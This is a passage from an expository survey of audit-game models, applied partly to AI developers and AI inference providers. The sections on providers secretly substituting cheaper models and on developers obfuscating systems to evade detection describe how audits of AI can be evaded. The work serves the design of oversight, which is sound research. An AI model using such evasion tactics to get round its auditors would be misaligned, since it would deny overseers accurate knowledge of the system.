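where p_k is the audit rate and pen(k) the penalty. The liar's true type does not appear in this expression, so the best available lie is worth the same amount, u, to everyone. Applicants entitled to more than u tell the truth, and those entitled to less than u lie. To hold the value of a lie to u, the auditor needs an audit rate of

p_k = (pay(k) − u) / pen(k).

Suppose the payments are 1, 2 and 3 and the penalties are 3, 4 and 5. No one has a reason to lie if u, the expected payoff from lying, is at most 1, which requires audit rates of 0, 1/4 and 2/5. If the auditor cuts the last two rates to 1/8 and 3/10, u rises to 1.5. Applicants entitled to 1 then lie, while everyone else stays honest.

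Larger claims need more auditing because developers gain more from making them falsely. This holds as long as penalties don't grow proportionally faster than payments. If the penalty for a false top claim were 12 instead of 5, an audit rate of 1/6 would be enough, which is lower than the rate needed for the middle claim.

### Why plan for the worst equilibrium?

Das and colleagues work through a case with two equally common types of applicant, low and high. The payments are 1 and 2, the penalties are 3 and 4, and an audit costs 1. The agency values a correctly classified low applicant at 3, a correctly classified high applicant at 4, and a low applicant who poses as a high one at 0. Only high claims are worth auditing, and the agency audits them at a rate p.

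A low applicant gets 1 by telling the truth and 2 − 4p by lying, so lying has no advantage once p reaches 1/4. If everyone is honest, the agency's payoff per applicant is ½ × (3 − 1) + ½ × (4 − 2 − p) = 2 − p/2. If all the low applicants lie, it is ½ × (0 − 2 + 3p) + ½ × (4 − 2 − p) = p.

| Audit rate on high claims | Low applicants | Agency's guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | lie | 0.20 |
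| 0.25 | are indifferent | 0.25 |
| 0.26 | tell the truth | 1.87 |
| 0.50 | tell the truth | 1.75 |

At a rate of exactly 1/4, any mixture of lying and honesty is an equilibrium, so the agency could get 1.875 but is guaranteed only 0.25. Just above 1/4, it is guaranteed almost 1.875. No rate is optimal, as in the two-by-two game when ties go against the auditor. Das and colleagues therefore look for a policy that comes within a chosen margin of the upper limit on the agency's guaranteed payoff, and their algorithm finds one in time proportional to the square of the number of types.

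The earlier models broke ties in the leader's favour, whereas Das and colleagues assume that the applicants settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the agency. With fixed audit rates, the agency gives up almost nothing by planning for this worst case. Raising the rate from 0.25 to 0.26 loses the agency 0.005 per applicant and avoids a possible loss of more than 1.6.

Caution requires more audits when the number of audits is fixed instead of the rate. Suppose the agency can do 20 audits for every 100 applicants in the example. If everyone is honest, there are 50 high claims, the audit rate is 40%, and applicants don't gain by lying. If all the low applicants lie, there are 100 high claims, the rate drops to 20%, and they do gain by lying. Both outcomes are equilibria. Das and colleagues prove that no policy can rule out the bad one unless the budget exceeds 25 audits per 100 applicants,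 although an honest population needs only about 12.5. The agency has to hold the other half in reserve to prevent a wave of false claims, even though it won't use those audits if everyone is honest.

Making every applicant honest isn't always worth the cost to the agency. If more than about 94% of applicants in the example really were high types, the agency would do better to pay every high claim without checking, because nearly all its audits would be of honest applicants. Das and colleagues find the same pattern in simulations with three types.

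The agency also needs to know how common each type is. If it doesn't know, it can learn from experience, because the short list of audit policies worth considering doesn't depend on those shares. Das and colleagues give an algorithm that tries these policies and increasingly favours the ones that have done well. Over T rounds, its average shortfall against the best fixed policy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T.

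### From benefit applicants to developers

The formula for the audit rate also applies to developers when a stronger claim earns them more. If customers pay extra for a privacy budget of 2 instead of 8, an auditor should concentrate on the developers that promise 2, and need not check whether those that promise the weakest acceptable budget have met a stricter one. The argument about fixed audit budgets applies too. If a regulator can audit only five developers a year, it deters each developer less when twenty make ambitious claims than when six do.

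The main difference is that an applicant's assets are already fixed when she reports them, whereas a developer chooses how well its system performs. The auditor therefore wants good performance from developers as well as true reports. A developer that truthfully promises very little meets the model's goal of truthful reporting without protecting anyone. Audits in the model also don't harm honest applicants, but an audited developer has to open its systems and may be falsely accused. Heavier checks on ambitious claims could thus lead it to promise less, or to shift its effort towards whatever the auditor measures.

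The assumption of perfect audits matters even more. In the two-type example, if audits catch only three in ten false claims, the required audit rate rises from 1/4 to 5/6. If they catch fewer than one in four, no rate is high enough. Das and colleagues leave imperfect verification to future work, along with small populations, in which one party's choice noticeably changes the mix of claims. Both gaps affect AI audits, the second because only a handful of companies develop the most capable models.

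### Watching past offenders more closely

An auditor that inspects repeatedly can also use its earlier findings. In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington used this idea to explain why US firms often complied with environmental rules even though inspections were rare and fines small. In his model, the regulator divides firms into two groups. Firms in the first group face few inspections and low fines, but a firm caught in violation moves to the second, where inspections are more frequent and fines are higher. It can return to the first group only by passing an inspection.

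Cason and Gangadharan (2006) give a numerical version in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. Compliance costs 200 per period. In the lenient group, the chance of inspection is 20% and the fine is 50. In the strict group, the chance is 50% and the fine is 300, and a firm that passes an inspection there returns to the lenient group with probability 0.9. The firm weights each period 0.9 times as much as the one before.

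In the strict group, the expected fine is 0.5 × 300 = 150, so a firm that considered only the current period would violate and save 50. But compliance also gives it a 45% chance of returning to the lenient group. Solving the model shows that expected future costs are about 277 lower in that group, so this chance is worth 0.45 × 0.9 × 277, or about 112. That exceeds the 50 saved by violating, so the firm complies. Harrington called this effect enforcement leverage. If the probability of return after a passed inspection falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the leverage is too weak and the firm violates.

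In the lenient group, however, the firm violates. Its expected fine is only 10, and the risk of being moved to the strict group adds about 50, far less in total than the 200 that compliance would cost. The firm spends about 69% of its time in the lenient group, so it complies only 31% of the time. The scheme sustains some compliance with small penalties, but only among firms in the strict group.

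Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, points out that targeting has no advantage if the regulator wants full compliance. Firms in the lenient group would then have to comply too, so their expected fine would have to be at least the cost of compliance. For partial compliance, she found a cheaper scheme than Harrington's, in which the regulator moves firms into the strict group at random and never inspects the lenient group. Firms in the strict group have a reason to comply because they must pass an inspection to leave it.

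The savings can be large. The next table compares the cheapest version of each scheme for a target of 31% compliance, using the same compliance cost and discounting and a maximum fine of 300.

| Scheme | Inspections per 100 firms per period |
|---|---|
| The same 31 firms always face a two-thirds chance of inspection | 20.5 |
| Harrington: firms caught violating enter the strict group | 15.5 |
| Friesen: firms enter the strict group at random | 9.2 |

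Friesen's scheme fails when the target is high or compliance is expensive relative to the maximum fine, because even guaranteed inspection in the strict group would then be too weak a threat.

People respond to leverage, though much less sharply than the model predicts. Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students play the firm's part. When compliance cost 200, students in the strict group chose to violate 37% of the time if return was likely and 49% of the time if it was unlikely. The model predicts 0% and 100%.

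False alarms limit how far a regulator can take this approach. Cason and Gangadharan discuss a scheme with a third group, for habitual offenders, which no firm can ever leave. The scheme greatly reduces violations if inspections are always accurate, but if inspectors sometimes wrongly accuse a compliant firm, every firm eventually ends up in that group and the regulator has to inspect them all in every period. An auditor relying on noisy privacy tests should therefore let developers leave such a group.

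Shimshack and Ward (2018) give a reason to doubt that past offenders should face harsher penalties as well as more inspections. In the enforcement of the US Clean Water Act, an additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators rather than frequent ones. The infrequent violators were no more responsive to the threat of punishment, but regulators rarely had to carry it out, so the threat cost little to maintain. The lowest-cost versions of Harrington's scheme set the lenient group's fine at zero, which makes sense only if punishing costs nothing, as it does in the model.

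High compliance under weak enforcement may have other causes. *Regulatory dealing* models an agency that tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. A lenient agency and mostly compliant firms are therefore not enough to show that leverage is the cause.

### Can suspicion replace routine audits?

The same questions arise for companies that run language models for customers. A provider can save money by secretly using a smaller model than the one the customer paid for. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service in which providers put down a deposit. When someone disputes an answer, a committee reruns the query, and the provider loses some or all of its deposit if the outputs don't match exactly. The service also runs random "light audits", which can't take the deposit themselves, so they deter cheating only if a mismatch leads someone to open a dispute.

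The usual test for whether such a system is safe is the deterrence condition for a single query. Cheating does not pay if a × s × D ≥ G, where a is the audit probability, D is the deposit, s is the share of the deposit taken each time the provider is caught, and G is the saving from cheating. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) show in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* that this test can fail when the same deposit backs many queries.

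Suppose the fee is 1, cheating saves 0.25, the audit probability is 0.2 and a caught provider loses half its deposit. A deposit of 2.5 just passes the test, because the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × 2.5 = 0.25. After the first catch, however, the deposit is 1.25 and the expected loss only 0.125, while cheating still saves 0.25. A provider that keeps cheating therefore comes out ahead. If v is the weight it gives the next round relative to the current one, deterring permanent cheating requires

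a × s × D ≥ G × (1 + v × a × s / (1 − v)).

At v = 0.95, the required deposit rises from 2.5 to 7.25. With an audit probability of 1% and a confiscated share of 20%, it rises by only about 4%, so the correction matters mainly where audits are frequent and penalties are large. Shang and colleagues report that persistent cheating would raise a provider's earnings by 1.5% to 8% in three existing systems, including EigenAI. This seems inconsistent with the deposits they report, which are 1,000 or more times the reward per query, because a deposit of about 130 times the reward already satisfies the formula for a system like EigenAI.

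Their remedy makes audits depend on suspicion. The system keeps a score for each provider, based on signs such as unusual outputs, changes in response time and disagreement with other providers. The audit rate is a fixed minimum plus a multiple of this score. Providers with a bad record also lose a larger share of their deposit when caught, and a provider that leaves can't withdraw its deposit at once. Shang and colleagues calculate the minimum rate needed at v = 0.95 with a deposit of only 0.30 times the fee:

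| Weight on suspicion | Audit rate for an honest provider | Audit rate for one that always cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 37% |
| 0.25 | 26% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 37% |

A provider that always cheats faces the same audit rate in every row, while an honest one is audited less often as the weight on suspicion rises. Shang and colleagues add that, without the other measures, no uniform audit rate could deter cheating with a deposit this small. By the formula above, the deposit would have to exceed 4.75.

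The saving on honest providers makes sense, but the claim about the deposit is wrong. In this calculation, a caught provider loses at most half its deposit, or 0.15, while cheating on a single query saves 0.25. Cheating once would therefore be profitable even if an audit were certain, and cheating twice would save 0.50, more than the entire deposit. The error seems to come from Shang and colleagues' condition for their mechanism, which compares the saving from one round with penalties from many later rounds, as if the deposit never ran down. The first row of the table also has a constant audit rate, so suspicion can't explain why the small deposit appears sufficient.

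The paper's simulations use a deposit of 3.125, about ten times larger. Even then, the most profitable strategy of steady cheating earned 6.2% more than honesty under the full mechanism, compared with 9.4% and 13.6% under two schemes that ignored the provider's history. The gain disappeared when the penalty for a provider with a clean record rose from 10% to 30% of the deposit. Taking the whole deposit the first time a provider was caught also made cheating unprofitable, but a single false alarm would then ruin an honest provider. Using suspicion to decide when to audit can reduce the number of audits, but providers must still stand to lose enough money if they are caught.

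The mechanism also works only if cheating leaves traces. Shang and colleagues tested nine pairs of open models from the Qwen2.5 family, in which a smaller or compressed model replaced the one the customer had ordered. The warning signal grew with the share of queries on which the provider cheated. It was also generally stronger when the substitute was much cheaper to run, so the most profitable substitutions were generally the easiest to notice. If a substitute matched the original on every signal and still saved money, the mechanism would do no better than routine audits. Privacy claims may be closer to this case, since the attacks of Noor and colleagues did not reveal whether a developer had used a privacy budget of 3 or 8.

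## Can the threat of an audit push effort in the wrong direction?

An auditor that checks some things more closely than others gives the developer a reason to focus on those and neglect the rest. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this for a system that can do several kinds of harm, such as making too many errors about particular groups of people. The auditor divides its limited follow-up capacity and measurement accuracy among the harms. Accuracy is limited because the auditor measures harm from people's records and adds noise to protect their privacy, within a fixed total privacy budget. This budget is the audit's own, not one the developer promises, so giving a harm a larger share makes the auditor's measurement of it more accurate.

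Burnat and Davidson describe audits of this kind as a future possibility rather than a current practice. Their argument about incentives depends only on some harms being easier to see than others, which is true in most audits.

### How effort follows scrutiny

Let the scrutiny s_j of harm j be the probability of follow-up multiplied by a score from 0 to 1 for how informative the measurement is. If the developer puts effort y_j into harm j, the harm falls to g_j(y_j) and the effort costs c_j(y_j). The developer minimises its exposure to the audit plus its costs,

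Σ s_j × g_j(y_j) + Σ c_j(y_j),

and its total costs can't exceed a cap B. Differentiating with respect to y_j, with a multiplier λ on the cap, gives

s_j × |g_j′(y_j)| = (1 + λ) × c_j′(y_j).

The left side is how much a little more effort reduces the developer's exposure, and the right side is the cost of that effort. If the developer has money to spare, λ is zero. The condition does not include how much the harm matters to society, so the developer considers this only if the auditor's scrutiny reflects it.

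The auditor weights each harm by its importance, w_j, and minimises the total weighted harm that the audit misses, Σ w_j × (1 − s_j) × g_j(y_j).

Burnat and Davidson work through an example with three harms that all start at 1 and have weights of 3, 1 and 1. Effort y reduces a harm to a fraction e^(−y) of its starting level and costs y²/2. A privacy budget of ε gives an informativeness score of 1 − e^(−ε), and the auditor has a total budget of 3. The cap on costs is 1.5, which is too high to matter, so the condition becomes s × e^(−y) = y.

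If the auditor treats the harms equally, each receives scrutiny of 1/3 × 0.632 = 0.211. The developer then puts effort of 0.177 into each harm, which leaves 0.838 of it, and the auditor's objective is about 3.308. If the auditor instead gives the first harm 60% of its follow-up and 80% of its privacy budget, the developer more than doubles its effort on that harm and puts almost none into the others. The objective falls to 2.742. The last two rows of the table show the results of the same equations for two other policies.

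| Auditor's policy | Effort on first harm | Effort on each other harm | Weighted harm that remains | Weighted harm the audit misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.177 | 0.177 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| 60% of follow-up and 80% of budget on the first harm | 0.375 | 0.049 | 3.97 | 2.74 |
| Follow-up and budget in proportion to the weights | 0.352 | 0.083 | 3.95 | 2.73 |
| Everything on the first harm | 0.549 | 0 | 3.73 | 2.09 |

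The fall in missed harm from 3.308 to 2.742 comes entirely from where the auditor looks. If the developer had left its effort at 0.177 on every harm, the audit would have missed slightly less, 2.732. But the developer's response reduces the weighted harm that remains, from 4.19 to 3.97. The two measures move in opposite directions because the auditor's objective counts detected harm as if it were gone. That is reasonable for an audit before release, when the developer can still fix what the auditor finds, but not for harm that people have already suffered.

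In the last row, the auditor abandons two of the three harms, and so does the developer. The auditor does better by concentrating on one harm because scrutiny is follow-up multiplied by accuracy, and spreading effort across all three lowers both factors for each harm. An auditor with a duty to every affected group could set a minimum level of scrutiny for each harm before optimising the rest.

### When the developer can't spend more

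In the three-harm case, effort on the lesser harms fell only because the auditor scrutinized them less. While λ is zero, effort on each harm depends only on the scrutiny of that harm. Extra scrutiny of one harm draws effort away from another only if the developer has reached its cap, because the added demand on the budget then raises λ for every harm.

A case with two equally important harms shows the difference. Both harms again start at 1. The auditor triples its scrutiny of the first, from 0.2 to 0.6, and keeps its scrutiny of the second the same.

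| | Effort on first harm | Effort on second harm | Total harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.169 | 0.169 | 1.689 |
| After, with no cap on costs | 0.402 | 0.169 | 1.514 |
| After, with costs capped at 0.04 | 0.263 | 0.103 | 1.671 |
| The same 0.04 spent evenly | 0.200 | 0.200 | 1.637 |

With the cap, the second harm gets worse even though the auditor watches it as closely as before. Whether such a cap exists is an empirical question. A developer with a fixed safety team and a release date probably has one for the next few months, but over several years it can hire more people.

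The theorem on strategic worsening compares the last two rows. It applies to two harms that start out equal and have the same effort and cost formulas as above. It assumes that the auditor watches the first harm more closely, that the developer spends its whole cap and works on both harms, and that w_2 × (1 − s_2) is at least as large as w_1 × (1 − s_1). The last condition means that the less-watched harm matters at least as much as the other after the auditor discounts what it detects. Under these conditions, the audit misses more weighted harm than it would if the developer had split the same money evenly between them. In the example, it misses 1.029 instead of 0.982.

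If the closely watched harm had four times the weight of the other, the last condition would fail, and the developer's response would leave slightly less undetected harm than an even split (1.951 against 1.965). Even the lopsided effort in the third row is better than no audit, because an unaudited developer would make no effort in this model and leave a total harm of 2.

In a May 2026 draft, Burnat and Davidson stated the theorem for any number of harms and reported that its conclusion held in all 1,600 simulated cases they checked. They later found a counterexample and narrowed the theorem to two harms. Strategic worsening therefore looks common in this model, but unequal scrutiny alone does not guarantee it.

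### Choosing where to look

The natural rule of auditing hardest where the initial harm was greatest can lead to a poor policy. In the three-harm case, it ignores the weights and gives equal shares, the worst policy in the table. Burnat and Davidson prove that the rule can fail even when the weights are equal. In their example, two harms start at the same level but the first is easier to measure, with a score of 1 − e^(−2ε) compared with 1 − e^(−ε) for the second. The rule gives each a privacy budget of 1, although the auditor already sees the first well and would learn more from extra accuracy on the second. If follow-up stays evenly divided, the best budgets are about 0.87 and 1.13, but they reduce the missed harm only from 0.948 to 0.943. A regulator therefore has little reason to worry about using the rule when harms matter equally.

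Burnat and Davidson wrote an algorithm to find better allocations in larger cases. It works out the developer's response to a policy, adjusts the policy and repeats. In simulations, it reduced missed harm by 5–14% compared with equal shares when all harms had the same weight, and by 20–44% when the weights differed. With differing weights, it also did 13–20% better than allocating in proportion to the weights. At the smallest privacy budget they tried, all the policies performed about equally, presumably because the auditor could see very little under any of them.

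Burnat and Davidson attribute the 13–20% gain to anticipating the developer's response, but the three-harm case suggests another explanation. An auditor that took the developer's effort as fixed would also put all its attention on the first harm, and would do 24% better than the proportional policy. Anticipation does help if the three weights are equal. An auditor that ignored the developer's response would then still pick a single harm and miss 2.03. It would miss 1.98 with equal shares and 1.91 by dividing its attention between two harms. A fairer test would run the algorithm again with the developer's effort held fixed and compare the two results.

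The simulations used invented harms and one main set of formulas, and the algorithm has to know the developer's costs. In the simulations, a measurement is also equally informative however much harm is left. In reality, a neglected harm grows and becomes easier to detect in noisy measurements, which would give the developer another reason not to neglect it. The simulated developer also can't tamper with the measurements, and Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that their results depend on this assumption.

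Raising the developer's loss per unit of exposure is another remedy, but the model leaves it out by fixing that loss at 1. If a regulator could raise the loss to 5 while keeping the follow-up shares equal, the developer in the three-harm case would put an effort of 0.586 into each harm. The remaining weighted harm would fall to 2.78, lower than under any policy in the table. Choosing at random which harm to follow up would add nothing, since the shares are already probabilities. Keeping the shares secret would leave the developer guessing, as with a secret number of tests.

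### When developers make their systems harder to audit

A developer can also influence how much an auditor can see. *From Black Box to Glass Box* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2025) studies how developers choose explainability, the extent to which people can understand what an algorithm does. Explainability helps a developer find and fix misconduct in its own system, but it may also help an auditor find any that remains. An earlier version, *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022), gives the full model.

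The developer chooses the level of explainability x and the probability q that its system complies. Its expected cost is

C(x) + Ψ(x, q) + (1 − q) × a × d(x) × P,

where a is the audit rate, d(x) the detection probability and P the fine. C(x) is the cost of moving away from the system's natural level of explainability, in either direction. Ψ(x, q) is the cost of complying, which falls as explainability rises. The auditor chooses a to minimise undetected harm plus the cost of auditing. In the basic version, neither side sees the other's choices.

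If explainability doesn't affect detection, the threat of an audit always encourages a developer to make its system more explainable, because this makes compliance easier. But if the chance of detection rises steeply with explainability, the developer may do better to obfuscate, making its system more opaque than it would have been without audits.

To put numbers on the working paper's example, let the natural level of explainability be 0, C = x²/2 and Ψ = q²/(1 + x). Misconduct does harm of 1, the fine is 4, and auditing at rate a costs a²/2. An audit catches misconduct with probability d = 0.5 + bx, which is one half at the natural level and rises by b with each unit of explainability.

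At x = 0, the developer complies a third of the time and the auditor audits a third of the time. A small increase in explainability would reduce the cost of compliance at a rate of q² = 1/9 and raise the expected fine at a rate of b × 2/3 × 1/3 × 4 = 8b/9. The developer therefore invests in explainability if b is below 1/8 and obfuscates if b is above 1/8.

| Effect of explainability on detection (b) | Explainability | Detection probability | Compliance | Total social cost |
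|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 50% | 36% | 0.71 |
| 0.125 | 0 | 50% | 33% | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | −0.23 | 43% | 22% | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | −0.47 | 22% | 5% | 1.04 |
| No audits | 0 | – | 0% | 1.00 |

The social cost adds up undetected harm and everything that both sides spend. It leaves out fines, which only move money around.

The 2022 paper concludes that audits are counterproductive when they cause obfuscation, and that governments should consider either leaving developers alone or setting a minimum standard of explainability. The first recommendation doesn't follow from obfuscation alone. At b = 0.3, audits make the system more opaque but still reduce the social cost from 1.00 to 0.81, because an unaudited developer has no reason to comply. In this example, audits do more harm than good only when b exceeds about 0.5, four times the level at which obfuscation begins. The abstract of the 2025 article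 drops the recommendation and warns that audits may lead to a proliferation of black-box algorithms.

The results depend on the assumption that explainability helps both the developer and the auditor. In an appendix, Lambin and Raizonville consider the extreme case, in which the developer's own staff understand the system with exactly the same probability as the auditor. The developer then invests in explainability only if it complies more than half the time. (The appendix puts the threshold at two-thirds, but the paper's general condition gives one half.) A developer that complies less often loses more from having its violations exposed than it gains from cheaper compliance.

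This also explains the uneven effect of fines. At b = 0.3, raising the fine from 1 to 4 worsens obfuscation, lowering explainability from −0.11 to −0.23. A fine of 9.6 eliminates it because the developer then complies 55% of the time. Compliance rises with each increase in the fine, so a regulator that judged a moderate fine only by how opaque systems had become would wrongly conclude that the fine had failed.

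In this model, if a system's natural detection probability is zero, the developer doesn't invest in explainability or compliance, and the auditor doesn't audit. Of the remedies considered, only a minimum standard would change this outcome.

### Should the auditor see how explainable a system is?

Lambin and Raizonville also consider a rule that forces developers to disclose their level of explainability before the auditor sets its audit rate. This makes the developer the Stackelberg leader in its choice of explainability, though its compliance stays hidden. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) calls openness towards regulators "audit transparency", to distinguish it from openness towards the people a system evaluates.

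Disclosure has two opposing effects. The auditor expects an explainable system to comply more often and so audits it less, which rewards the developer for investing in explainability. But the auditor also knows that an audit of an explainable system is more likely to succeed, which is a reason to audit it more. Lambin and Raizonville call this second effect regulatory opportunism. With b = 0 in the example, only the first effect operates, so disclosure raises explainability from 0.10 to 0.22. With b = 0.3, the second effect is stronger, so disclosure lowers explainability from −0.23 to −0.40 and compliance from 22% to 15%.

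The problem arises because the auditor can't commit to an audit policy. Lambin and Raizonville suggest that a legislature could rewrite the auditor's objective so that it no longer depends on how easy detection is. A fixed audit rate would have the same effect, but in the example it would only bring explainability back to −0.23. An auditor that can both observe explainability and commit to a policy can do better by promising to audit opaque systems more often. At b = 0.3, it would only need to announce a rate of 35% for any system below its natural level of explainability and 33% for the rest. The developer gains so little from obfuscation here that this small difference deters it, so the auditor never has to use the higher rate.

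A minimum standard works without such a promise. If the developer may not go below the natural level, the social cost in the example is 0.72 for every b above 0.125, including the cases where audits alone did worse than nothing. But to enforce the standard, a regulator has to define and measure explainability, which Lambin and Raizonville recognise as a serious obstacle. The standard can also be set too high. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) shows that allowing only models simple enough to be fully transparent is inefficient when the best models are complex and the developer's aims are not too far from the regulator's.

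The model puts the burden of proof on the auditor, so a developer escapes the fine if the auditor can't understand its system. Lambin and Raizonville note that requiring developers to prove their innocence would give them a much stronger incentive to make their systems explainable, but would also expose honest developers of opaque systems to fines. The model also rules out false accusations. If auditors sometimes fined compliant developers because they misunderstood a system, those developers would have a reason to make their systems clearer.

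Finally, the auditor can choose tests that depend less on the developer's help. Noor and colleagues, for example, checked whether a model gives out phone numbers planted in its training data, which doesn't require understanding how the model works. When such a test can settle a claim, b is probably close to zero, so the threat of an audit should encourage the developer to understand its own system. A claim about why a model rejects certain loan applicants is harder to check from the outside, so the developer is likely to be more tempted to obfuscate.

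## What makes auditors inspect at all?

In most of the models so far, the auditor has a reason to catch a breach. It suffers from the harm, keeps the fine or has already paid for its inspections. Outside auditors of AI systems may have no such reason. A university lab that exposes a false privacy claim pays for the computing time, while everyone who uses the product benefits. A firm that the developer hires may lose the contract if it finds a breach.

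### When everyone hopes that somebody else will check

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which one person's effort benefits a whole group. Each member would rather leave the effort to someone else, but they all lose if nobody acts. Suppose a product is in breach and N independent auditors could expose it. Each auditor gains 5 if at least one of them audits, but auditing reduces an auditor's own payoff by 1. They decide at the same time, without consulting each other.

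A lone auditor would certainly audit and get 4. With two or more auditors who all behave alike, the equilibrium is for each to skip the audit with some probability q. Auditing gives 4 for certain, while skipping gives 5 unless all the others skip too, or 5 × (1 − q^(N−1)) on average. The two are equal when q^(N−1) = 1/5, so the chance that nobody audits is

q^N = (1/5)^(N/(N−1)).

| Auditors | Chance that each one audits | Chance that nobody audits |
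|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.197 |

As the group of auditors grows, the chance that nobody audits approaches 0.2, which is the cost of an audit divided by its benefit. Each auditor's expected payoff is 4 at every group size, the same as if it were the only auditor.

This is a reason to doubt that a crowd of users poses a stronger threat than a few professionals. Adding users increases the number who could expose a breach, but it makes each one less willing to try, and the overall chance of exposure falls slightly. In the herd audit example, a panel of eleven users caught 93% of the largest breaches, but only because all eleven inspected.

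The calculation takes the breach as given. If the developer also responds, as in the two-by-two inspection game, it randomizes between complying and breaching only when the chance of at least one audit is exactly 0.4. An auditor's check makes a difference only if nobody else checks, so when there are more auditors, the breach rate must be higher to make auditing worthwhile. The breach rate is 0.2 with one auditor, as before, 0.26 with two and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches one third as the number of auditors grows. The chance of at least one audit remains 0.4 throughout.

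Experiments support only part of the theory. In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but the chance that nobody volunteered did not rise with group size. One reason may be that some people like to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave a $10 bonus to all but one member of a group and let those who received it give up $1 or $4 to help the one who didn't. Between 15% and 36% volunteered at the first possible moment, even though someone else might have done it. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the group learned who had helped. If only 15% of potential auditors are like this, a group of thirty will almost certainly include one. But fewer people were this eager when helping cost $4, and a serious audit costs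 far more.

Auditors also differ in their costs, and a larger group is more likely to include one that can audit cheaply. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Welfare in the volunteer’s dilemma*, show that the average member then always gains from a larger group, even where the chance of success falls. A regulator that cares mainly about whether someone finds the breach therefore can't assume that a larger group is better.

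### Three ways to stop the free-riding

One remedy is to pay for each audit. A payment of 0.5 halves the auditor's net cost and lowers the limit from 0.2 to 0.1. A payment that more than covers the cost makes everyone audit, but then a hundred auditors may all examine the same product. Chen, Gross and Dieckmann study a fixed reward shared among the volunteers, which limits the expense. With a shared reward of 2, two auditors would never both skip the audit. The chance that nobody audits would be about 0.04 with ten auditors and 0.06 in a very large group. This is much lower than without the reward, but it still rises with group size.

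When developers respond, a bounty for finding breaches can reduce them but cannot eliminate them, because auditors earn it only if developers keep breaching. In a large crowd of auditors, paying 2 to each one that catches a breach would bring the breach rate from one third back to 0.2.

Pooling can also help if auditors share tools and evidence, so that each one's work lowers the others' costs. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) shows that a larger group may then be more likely to act. But the cost has to fall steeply with each extra participant. If each one halves everyone's cost, the chance that nobody audits still rises from 1.2% with two auditors to 3.7% with ten. If each one cuts the cost to a fifth, that chance falls from 0.23% to 0.11%.

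The cheapest remedy is to make one auditor responsible. That auditor will always audit, because its benefit of 5 exceeds the cost of 1, and the others can stay out. The group then pays for one audit instead of an average of about 1.6. If no one has the authority to assign the job, organising the auditors into teams partly solves the problem. *Multiple teams and the volunteer's dilemma* (Konrad, 2025) models teams whose members coordinate with each other but not with other teams, and the group's total payoff depends on the number of teams. Two teams of five, each weighing its members' combined benefit of 25 against a cost of 1, would both skip the audit only 0.16% of the time. Konrad adds that very large teams are not worth forming if coordination becomes increasingly costly as a team grows.

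### Pay for catching breaches, or for not missing them?

Making an auditor responsible isn't enough to get good inspections if inspecting well loses it money. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) studies how a government should pay private auditors when it can't tell good ones from bad ones.

The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor first chooses either to invest in high-quality methods, which detect unsafe development with probability 0.6 in the main example, or to remain low-quality and detect nothing. Before any government payment, a high-quality auditor loses 1 and a low-quality auditor gets 0. The companies see this choice and then compete in pairs to bring a new system to market. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster that would make it lose the prize. An auditor that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one.

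A flat payment to every auditor changes nothing, since low quality still pays better. Bova and colleagues therefore compare two schemes. "Adversarial" incentives pay the auditor a bounty for each unsafe company it catches. "Vigilant" incentives pay every auditor in advance, and the government takes the money back if the auditor missed unsafe behaviour that it should have caught. With a payment of 1.2, an auditor's payoffs are as follows:

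| What the companies do | High quality, bounty | Low quality, bounty | High quality, vigilant | Low quality, vigilant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always develop safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never develop safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Develop safely only if the auditor is high-quality | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

An auditor earns more from high quality than from low quality in only one case, when it has vigilant incentives and companies adjust to the auditor they face. If it is paid a bounty for catching violations, a good auditor deters the companies and so earns nothing. It then stops investing in quality, and the companies go back to cutting corners. A larger bounty wouldn't help, because a good auditor would still have no violations to catch.

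Letting the auditor keep the fines did reduce breaches in the simultaneous inspection game, where some breaches always continued and the auditor could profit from them. Here the auditor moves first, and companies that see its investment comply, so it has no fines to collect. Unlike the leading auditor in the inspection game, it also loses nothing when a company is unsafe, and moving first helps society only if the leader has a stake in whether companies are safe.

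Vigilant incentives improve safety if three conditions hold. First, the audits must be good enough to change what companies do. Second, the payment must exceed the extra cost of high quality, which is 1 in the example. Third, the government must discover what the auditors missed, and the model assumes that it always does. If it discovers only a share v of the failures, a low-quality auditor usually keeps its money, and the payment has to exceed 1/v. At a discovery rate of 20%, the payment must exceed 5 instead of 1.

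Even then, not every auditor becomes high-quality. Bova and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy others who earn more. Once all the companies are safe, a low-quality auditor earns a payoff of 1.2 and a high-quality one earns 0.2, so auditors grow complacent and unsafe development can return. The benefits are also weaker when there are only ten AI companies, which is closer to the number developing the most capable models.

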